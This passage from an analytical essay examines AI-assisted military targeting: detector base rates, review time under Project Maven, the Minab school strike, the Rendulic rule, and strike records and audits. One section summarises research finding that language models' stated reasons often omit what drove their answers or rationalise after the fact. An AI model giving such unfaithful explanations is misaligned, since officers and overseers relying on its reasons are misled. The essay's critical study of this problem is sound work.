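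A flag's value also depends on where the army uses the detector. If half of the 1,000 buildings were military, as they might be on a large base, 95 percent of the detector's flags would be right. If strikes on the original town destroy 15 of its 20 military buildings and the army runs the same detector on what remains, only about 9 percent of the flags will be right. The army should therefore require more supporting evidence for each new flag after it has destroyed the obvious targets, even if the detector is as accurate as before.

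A flag with a 28 percent probability of being correct doesn't meet even Norway's more-likely-than-not standard. Adding the radio signals raises the probability enough to meet it, but about one in five strikes on that evidence would hit a civilian building, which is hard to describe as the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require.

### Why a confidence score does not show that an attack is lawful

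Suppose the software shows a confidence score of 0.95 beside the truck. The score is a number that the model computes from its input, not necessarily a 95 percent chance that the truck is a lawful target. Nobody knows whether 95 percent of the labels with that score are right unless somebody has compared such scores with what the objects turned out to be.

Even a score that was accurate in testing may be wrong in the field. If half of the buildings in the detector's test were military, a flag meant a 95 percent chance that the flagged building was military. In the town, a flag from the same detector means a 28 percent chance, because a smaller share of the buildings are military.

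The label may also be correct but the attack still unlawful, for example if the launcher is a wreck or the officer's own side has captured it. If there is an 80 percent chance that the truck is a launcher, and nine in ten launchers in the area are lawful targets, there is a 72 percent chance that the truck is a lawful target.

Proportionality is even harder to express as a number. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in the farmhouse at noon and how far the blast will reach, and both estimates are useful to a commander. But the formula in the previous section also requires values for destroying the launcher and for the harm of killing the driver, and no sensor can measure either. A program could learn from earlier approvals how much harm commanders have accepted, but it would then be predicting what commanders usually do. That prediction is not a reason to accept the harm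 this time, particularly if commanders have been accepting too much.

Numbers can help check whether a commander's judgments are consistent. A defender of calculation can argue that every approval already implies how much military gain would justify a death. A commander who accepts one probable death to destroy a launcher has in effect made that judgment, and writing it down as a number might reveal that he applied a different standard yesterday. But the number would record a judgment that somebody had already made, so it could not be the reason for that judgment.

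An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes a difficult decision about whether to carry out a lawful strike. Intelligence officers have found an enemy commander in a crowded district, near a site of great cultural importance. He is responsible for many deaths, and the expected civilian harm is within the limits. But he is also talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and a strike would almost certainly end those talks. Then he prepares to leave for an unknown destination. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The ceasefire is mainly a matter for the policy adviser, but both advisers lack a common unit for comparing what the strike would gain with what it would destroy.

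### Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

A language model could supply reasons along with the flag by adding a paragraph to the truck's file that mentions launch rails, fresh tracks and rockets fired nearby the night before. The officer can look for the rails in the image, and if he finds them, they support the strike regardless of what produced the recommendation. Or he can trust the recommendation because the paragraph sounds like a sensible account of how the model reached it. That is reasonable only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the recommendation.

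Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint into a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints behind its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions and found that they mentioned the hints about 40 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model.

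Young also searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. This matters for targeting because a busy officer is more likely to see a short final answer than pages of notes.

A model's reasoning may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a planted hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. A person may likewise get an idea from a colleague, find good grounds for it and report only the grounds. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also rationalised their answers after the fact when asked ordinary questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length generally did so less.

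In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer on 2,500 invented applications and varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed, it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of responses. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. This should worry anyone who reads targeting files, because a fact such as "parked under trees" could be used just as flexibly, since it fits both a hidden launcher and a driver who wanted shade.

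There is also evidence that explanations are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They showed other models a model's answer in one case and asked them to predict its answer in a similar one, with and without its explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 percent of prediction errors. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones.

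But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

It is unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points each time model size doubled. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

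Another experiment tested whether a model's stated reasons were true and whether they affected its choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles and name a fact that a rejected profile lacked. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the profile. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two sets showed no clear difference.

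None of these experiments used targeting files, and some of the models were small, so the error rates may not carry over. They still support treating each stated reason as a claim to check against the evidence. But explanations may discourage that checking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research in which the presence of an explanation could create trust even though its content was random. A well-written paragraph about launch rails might therefore make the officer less likely to look for them.

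### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran gives some idea of how much time there might be for all this checking. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Google was the first contractor but let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested, and Palantir took over in 2024. The system now combines satellite images and other sensor data with intelligence on enemy troops and information about available forces, and gives commanders options for a strike. During the war, people could query Maven in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude.

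The software replaced a good deal of manual work. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas, describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

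The campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. Newsmax quotes a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day by the third week. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, said that his command had built a system that could handle over 1,000 targets a day, and more if necessary.

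A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets a day has about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work would have about 29 minutes for each target. The table also shows the effect of other arrangements and of a slower pace of 400 targets a day.

| Arrangement | 1,000 strikes a day | 400 strikes a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews every target | 86 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
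| 20 reviewers, one for each target | 29 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, two for each target | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, one for each flag, when only 28 percent of flags are right | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |

The last row allows for the files that reviewers reject. With the detector from the invented town, reviewers would have to examine nearly 3,600 flags to find 1,000 real targets. Every row also assumes that reviewing continues around the clock without a break, so keeping 20 reviewers at work would require at least 40 people on 12-hour shifts.

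These figures are averages, not a record of what anyone did, and the number of reviewers is hypothetical. Staff can also study fixed targets, such as airfields, long before a war begins. But early reviews go out of date, which by one account is how a school in Minab ended up on a target list. Someone therefore still has to recheck each target shortly before the strike.

A reviewer with 29 minutes can study the images, look for evidence against the strike and telephone the radio team. But if one commander must approve every strike, he still has only 86 seconds for each, however many reviewers there are. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. At 86 seconds per strike, a commander's decision could be reasonable only if he had good reason to believe that other people had done those checks.

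### Does AI free time for judgment?

The military answers that AI gives people more time for judgment by taking over tedious work. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the US command that ran the campaign, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Analysts who no longer spend the day copying detections from one system to another have more time to ask whether the truck is a launcher.

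War on the Rocks proposes using AI to improve the oversight itself. Software could find relevant precedents, warn of objections from allies, and challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This is promising because a program can search for evidence against a thousand strikes without tiring. But it would have to use different data from the system it was checking. Otherwise, it could be as little help as the second program that studied the same satellite images.

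Critics reply that armies use the time they save to attack more targets. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that precise identification matters little if the volume and speed of targeting leave people no time to catch mistakes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor in an interview that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

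There is little public evidence about Maven's effect on civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of the software in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which had increased. This counts against the claim that better technology automatically protects civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because other aspects of the campaign may also have changed.

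Both sides could be right about what the technology makes possible. Suppose a team spends 50 minutes preparing each file and 10 minutes reviewing it, and software cuts the preparation to 5 minutes. The team can now review each file for 55 minutes and still finish one an hour, or keep the 10-minute review and finish four. The commander chooses between these options by setting the number of targets. NDTV reports a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each.

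The review may also take longer than before. War on the Rocks concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that software that sorts the options can determine which ones a commander sees. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. To do that, they need both time and the software's error rates.

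The Pentagon could test its claim by comparing how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected, before and after Maven. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system had performed in Iran.

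## What must be shown afterwards, and by what standard?

After a missile hits, investigators know what was really there, which the commander did not. A court must set that knowledge aside when it judges the commander's decision. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who devastated northern Norway to delay enemy forces, which then barely pursued him.

### General Rendulic's mistake

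In the autumn of 1944 Lothar Rendulic was leading a German army out of Finland and across Finnmark, the northernmost part of Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him. To deny them shelter and transport, his men drove out most of the population, burned houses, and destroyed bridges and ports. But the Soviet army stopped not far inside Norway. American judges later tried Rendulic at Nuremberg with other generals in the Hostages Trial, which was mainly about the killing of hostages in the Balkans.

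The laws of war allowed an army to destroy property only if military necessity demanded it. According to the judgment in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the tribunal accepted that the devastation Rendulic was charged with might well look unnecessary in retrospect. But it asked only whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" in the situation as it appeared to him. The judges decided that he had and acquitted him of this charge. They convicted him of others and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

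The judges had more than Rendulic's word to go on. Soviet troops could have followed him by several land routes or landed behind him from the sea, and the gun emplacements and foxholes his men had dug were still visible years later. He could not have invented this evidence after the war to suit his defence.

The rule protects a careful officer who mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher, so by the same logic it should not protect one who strikes without opening the file, even if the target turns out to be a real launcher.

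### What a commander should have found out

Read literally, the judgment required only an honest belief. An officer who approves forty unread files may honestly believe that all of them show launchers. Later courts and governments have therefore also asked whether the belief was reasonable. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, traces the reasonable commander standard to this case and considers the standard especially important in air war, where commanders rely on intelligence that may be outdated or false. When Britain, Germany and several other states joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information "reasonably available" to them at the time, which includes what they could have found by asking.

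In September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them villagers who had come to collect fuel. Before the strike, Klein had an informant asked repeatedly whether civilians were there, and the informant said no. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent.

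Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated properly. The court ruled against him in 2021, partly because prosecutors had compared Klein's account with radio recordings and infrared footage from the aircraft, which Klein could not have changed afterwards. One can still doubt that Klein did enough, because he relied heavily on one informant and turned down the pilots' offer to fly low over the crowd as a warning.

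The American review of a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 was even more forgiving. The strike killed ten civilians, including an aid worker whom the drone's operators had watched for hours and mistaken for a bomber. An Air Force general found that the team had read innocent behaviour as confirmation of its suspicions, and that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, though easy to miss. He called the strike an honest mistake that broke no law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. But a team's honesty doesn't show that its efforts were reasonable if it looked only for signs of guilt.

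Even an unreasonable mistake is not necessarily a crime. The judges who tried General Galić over the siege of Sarajevo held that recklessness could be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. An officer who skims a file and misses a warning may therefore put his state in breach of the duty to verify targets without committing a war crime. If he reads the warning and approves the strike anyway, he is much more likely to be convicted.

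### When a state must investigate

No treaty requires an inquiry into every civilian death in war. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest breaches, such as the wilful killing of people the conventions protect. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to act when subordinates break the rules. The ICRC also considers states bound by customary law to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. In practice, a credible allegation usually triggers the duty. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that, after the strike on the school in Minab, the UN human rights office said that "the onus is on the forces that carried out the attack to investigate it".

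Human rights law can require more. The European Court of Human Rights expects an investigation to be prompt, independent and able to find out who was responsible, and to keep the victims' families sufficiently informed. That court has no authority over the United States. Israel's Supreme Court imposed a similar duty in the Targeted Killings judgment.

American policy goes further than the general law of armed conflict in one respect. A 2016 executive order directs the Pentagon to review or investigate incidents involving civilian casualties and to consider information from all relevant sources, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog. The order does not require evidence of a crime before a review begins.

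To apply the Rendulic rule to a strike planned with AI, investigators have to establish:

- what the weapon hit, and whom it killed
- what the approver knew, and what he could reasonably have found out
- what analysts, lawyers and software contributed, and what each of them left out
- whether anyone broke the law, and what has to change even if nobody did

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. The fullest account of how the strike happened is Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation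 based largely on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and was separated from the base by walls, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site kept its old classification as a Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

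The officials described several missed chances to catch the error. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work that once took hours. Some people at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon staff who worked to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and might not have caught the mistake.

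Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not the company's job to vouch for the data in Maven or to spot flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one. If the officials are right, some staff relied on a check that nobody had been assigned to carry out.

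The Rendulic rule is hard to apply to the person who approved the target, because the public does not know what that person saw. The approver would have had some reason to approve the site if the screen described it as a naval headquarters confirmed the week before, but should have questioned a classification that was several years old. The commander probably could not have obtained the analyst's note, but the satellite images were commercially available, and the school had a website.

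The state's position is weaker than any one officer's. The note was in the state's own computers, and the state had decided how to connect them. If every officer reasonably relied on the previous one, the Rendulic rule might clear each of them even though the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in that duty, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That phrase matters because negligence alone is not normally enough for a war crime.

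Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Her reply did not address what the targeting staff had checked.

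### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Choosing an outsider helps, but Central Command ordered the inquiry into its own strike. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the explosion to an American attack. In July Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Yet officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible, and that by September the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

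In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The report was still unpublished on 27 November, after the elections, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

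Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. Senators proposed to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he submitted it (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by calling the investigation unfinished.

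There is no agreed death toll either. Early figures from Iranian officials and UN experts were mostly higher than later ones, and Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* (2026) gives several of them. The UN mission cited a count that Minab's prosecutor had published in April, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

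| Who gave the figure | Number killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | 150 students | Stewart and Ali |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 to 180, mostly girls | Fox News |
| Later UN statements | At least 168, almost all women and girls | Tehran Times |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including 120 pupils | Báo Gia Lai |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |
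| EFE, a Spanish news agency, November | 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker | ABC Color |

EFE's numbers add up to the prosecutor's 156. They include 73 boys and 47 girls, which contradicts the early statements that nearly all the dead were female. The United States has not published its own count. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what the attackers could have foreseen, not on the exact number of dead. But an inquiry has to identify the dead before it can answer to their families.

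One father, whose son Alí died at the school, told EFE that he wanted to know how and why a country with the best satellites and missiles had attacked it. He also wanted an apology and a trial. Families have begun a civil case in Tehran, and the first hearing was in late November.

### "No way of knowing"

After Minab, officials could at least say that staff had used Maven, but in an earlier case the military could not establish even that. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped to narrow down the targets (The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). Moore told Bloomberg (2024) that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the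 end".

One of the strikes in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence, which did not explain the strike. His brother says they received no compensation from the United States.

When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) points out the contradiction. The second answer makes the first almost worthless, because an investigator who cannot tell whether staff used AI will find no indication of it even if they did.

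It also undermines Moore's assurance. A person may have checked every step that night, but nobody can confirm that for this strike without knowing which steps involved AI. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they cover whether civilians died but not the technology used to pick the target. A label on each intelligence product would fix part of this with little effort. The intelligence agency that runs Maven's image recognition has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence.

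### The record of an approval

To reconstruct an approval, an investigator needs to know what the software did and what the person did with it. The Senate's draft defence bill would require systems to keep "records of target selection data and logic". On a natural reading, that wording covers what the software did much better than what the person did.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it | Does the Senate wording cover it? |
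|---|---|---|
| Images and reports used, with dates and origins | Whether the evidence was old, or two "sources" were really one | Yes |
| Model version, settings and threshold for a match | Why the software labelled or ranked the target as it did | Probably |
| The output as it appeared on screen, with any warnings | What the approver was in a position to know | Unclear |
| When the approver opened the file, which images he viewed and for how long | Whether he had time to consider it | Not clearly |
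| Objections from staff, and the replies | Whether someone had raised the doubt beforehand | No |
| The approver's reasons, in his own words | What he relied on | No |
| The last check before impact | Whether anyone confirmed that the target was still there and still lawful | Unclear |

Investigators need the original output because they may not be able to reproduce it. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike on Minab, so checking the school in today's version would not show what staff saw in February. A language model can also give different answers to the same question on different days.

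The approver must record his reasons before the strike. If he writes them afterwards, he may sincerely remember noticing launch rails that he first saw in the wreckage. A record made beforehand would also stop an army from replacing a bad reason with a better one found later, such as shells hidden under the grain. Viewing time is cruder evidence, since an officer can leave a file open while he talks to a colleague, but four seconds is too short to study two images and a damage estimate.

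A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff comes closer to what an investigator needs. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that it would require the Pentagon to document "decision-making processes" as well as target selection, for review after an engagement. That phrase could cover objections and stated reasons, though the Pentagon might also comply by recording only the steps it followed and who signed off.

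### Auditing strikes that nobody complains about

Records are of little use if nobody reads them. The Pentagon had been building a system to review them under an August 2022 plan, which set 11 objectives for preventing and responding to civilian harm. In May 2026, the Office of Inspector General reported that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. The department then had a civilian harm database on track to begin operating in October 2025.

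Then officials proposed to cut or abolish much of the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the department acted as though he had. The Army stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other work. The department did not fully meet any of the 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

The inspector general warned that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security reads the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is already breaking the law. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but, according to the inspector general, supplied no new evidence.

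The missing database matters to inquiries such as the one into Minab. On the day the review came out, the American commander of the war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The database could have helped them do so. A former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre thought the review too mild and called it a "whitewash". Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the backlash could lead to the cuts being partly reversed.

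Even a fully staffed programme would miss many careless approvals if it looked only at reported harm. An officer who approves strikes without opening a file, destroying ninety launchers and ten lorries, will be questioned about the lorries at most, and perhaps not all of them, because some drivers will die where no reporter or relative can investigate. Auditors can find the rest by reviewing approvals at random, including those that hit real launchers.

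Auditors need to read only a small sample of the files. If officers approve one file in twenty without opening it, auditors who pick 60 files at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one of the unopened files, whether the army approved 1,000 strikes or 100,000. At half an hour per file, four auditors could finish in a day. They could also compare the software's labels with what the missiles hit, which would give reviewers the error rates they need for the next approval.

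Such an audit uses hindsight, but this need not conflict with the Rendulic rule. In a review of *Honest Errors?*, a book about the Hostages Trial, Mohr, a librarian at the ICRC, agrees that courts should not use hindsight but thinks commanders can use it to learn from mistakes and save lives. An auditor can therefore tell a careful officer that he misidentified a vehicle without blaming him for it.

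### Secrets, delay and defensive writing

The most obvious objection to keeping such records is that they contain secrets. A log of the software's inputs could expose an informant or the limits of a sensor. An enemy could also learn from it which features make the software label a truck as a launcher, and so how to disguise a launcher. A single archive of every approval would be especially valuable to spies. These are good reasons to divide the archive, restrict access and publish only summaries, but they don't justify keeping no records, since armies already keep secret files on their targets. Secrecy also doesn't explain some of the silence about Minab, since the Pentagon could say whether anyone had looked at a recent image of the school without revealing how good its own satellites are.

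Keeping a record causes delay only where a person has to supply the information. Software can automatically store its inputs, its output and the times when someone opened a file, but stating reasons takes longer. If a commander dictated a reason for each of 1,000 strikes a day, at 30 seconds each, he would spend more than eight hours a day dictating and use 30 of the 86 seconds available for each target. Shared among 20 reviewers, the same work would take 25 minutes each. If troops under fire need a strike before anyone can dictate a reason, the officer can record his reasons immediately afterwards and mark them as late. Mistakes also take up time. Joint Staff officials and combatant commands told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and pull staff away from their normal duties.

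The objection about defensive writing is the hardest to answer. Officers who expect an investigator to read their words may copy a safe formula into every file, and analysts may keep a doubt to themselves if logging it could ruin a colleague. Aviation has a partial remedy. After a serious crash, the US Air Force can promise witnesses confidentiality in a safety investigation meant to prevent the next accident, and hold a separate investigation that produces a public report. An army could do the same after a mistaken strike, as long as both sets of investigators had the automatic log and the confidentiality covered only what witnesses told the safety team. The log would also make a formula riskier to use, because it could show that an officer who claimed to have compared images from two sensors had opened only one.

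## Does having to give reasons improve the decision?

A duty to state reasons protects civilians only if it changes what an officer does before approving a strike. An officer can meet it on paper by copying the same safe sentence into every file, without thinking about any of the targets. Psychologists have been testing since the 1980s whether having to give reasons changes how people make decisions, but mostly on students and seldom with decisions like using a weapon.

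### Whom the officer expects to convince

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on what happens when people have to justify their judgments to someone. They concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically mainly when:

- people learn that they must explain themselves before they form an opinion
- they don't know what the audience thinks
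- the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask
- the audience is more interested in how they decided than in the result

Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment at all. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they can simply say it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to put their effort into defending what they did, which Tetlock calls "post-decisional bolstering". If they don't know what the audience wants to hear and have not yet committed themselves, they have to work out what a reasonable critic might object to.

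Approvals in a fast air campaign could easily fail to meet these conditions. If a general has announced a goal of 1,000 targets a day, his staff know he wants them to approve strikes. An officer who has to explain himself only after a missile has hit a school is defending a decision he has already made. It should work better to tell officers in advance that an outside auditor, whose opinions they don't know, will read a random selection of their files.

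The auditor also has to choose whether to judge results or methods. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, consider this choice for intelligence analysts. Judging analysts by results rewards and punishes them for luck, and managers can improve their scores by taking on easier predictions. But judging analysts by their methods can lead them to spend their effort on looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers recommend experimenting with mixtures of the two. An army that audited only the written reasons would probably get better-written reasons but not necessarily better decisions, so it also needs to compare the reasons with what the missiles hit.

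Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them any better at the task. Suppose an officer reviews files on 100 launchers and 100 lorries, and approves strikes on 95 of the launchers and 40 of the lorries. After a reprimand he demands stronger evidence, and approves 60 launchers and 5 lorries. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two things apart by converting each approval rate to a score on the normal curve and subtracting one from the other:

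- Before the reprimand: 1.64 − (−0.25) = 1.9
- After the reprimand: 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.9

The officer is no better at recognising a launcher than before. He now spares 35 more lorries and 35 more launchers. That may be well worth doing, but an army that wants him to spare the lorries and still hit the launchers has to give him better evidence or more time.

### Does accountability make people check the machine?

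Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were.

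The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average even though the gauges contradicted the aid. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They underestimated its reliability, guessing about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. They probably followed its wrong instructions because checking the gauges took attention they needed for the joystick.

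Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then found that accountability helped with a similar task when students expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. An officer who has to explain every evening why his queue is so long is accountable for speed, which is unlikely to improve his decisions.

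The result was weaker with professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a simulator study of airline-type pilots in which making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance, possibly because pilots know that a mistake can kill them. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

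In another experiment, in which people used AI to help select job applicants, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found that people checked more thoroughly if they had been told about the system's errors, but not if they had been told that they were responsible for the decision. Commanders may remain legally responsible, as officials stress, but telling them how often the software mislabels lorries would probably do more to protect a farmer driving one than reminding them of that responsibility.

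### How easily people change their minds

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the part of a drone operator. They saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, and each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its responses were random.

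In the laboratory, 135 participants got 72 percent of their first answers right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 54 percent. In an online version with 423 people, they reversed 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance. Participants who reversed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs.

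*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined whether experience with AI affects how much people rely on its advice. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice and let them change their answers. After advice from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Some of these switches corrected a mistake, so the percentages measure reliance rather than error. If experience caused the differences, a short introductory course could make officers more reliant on the software.

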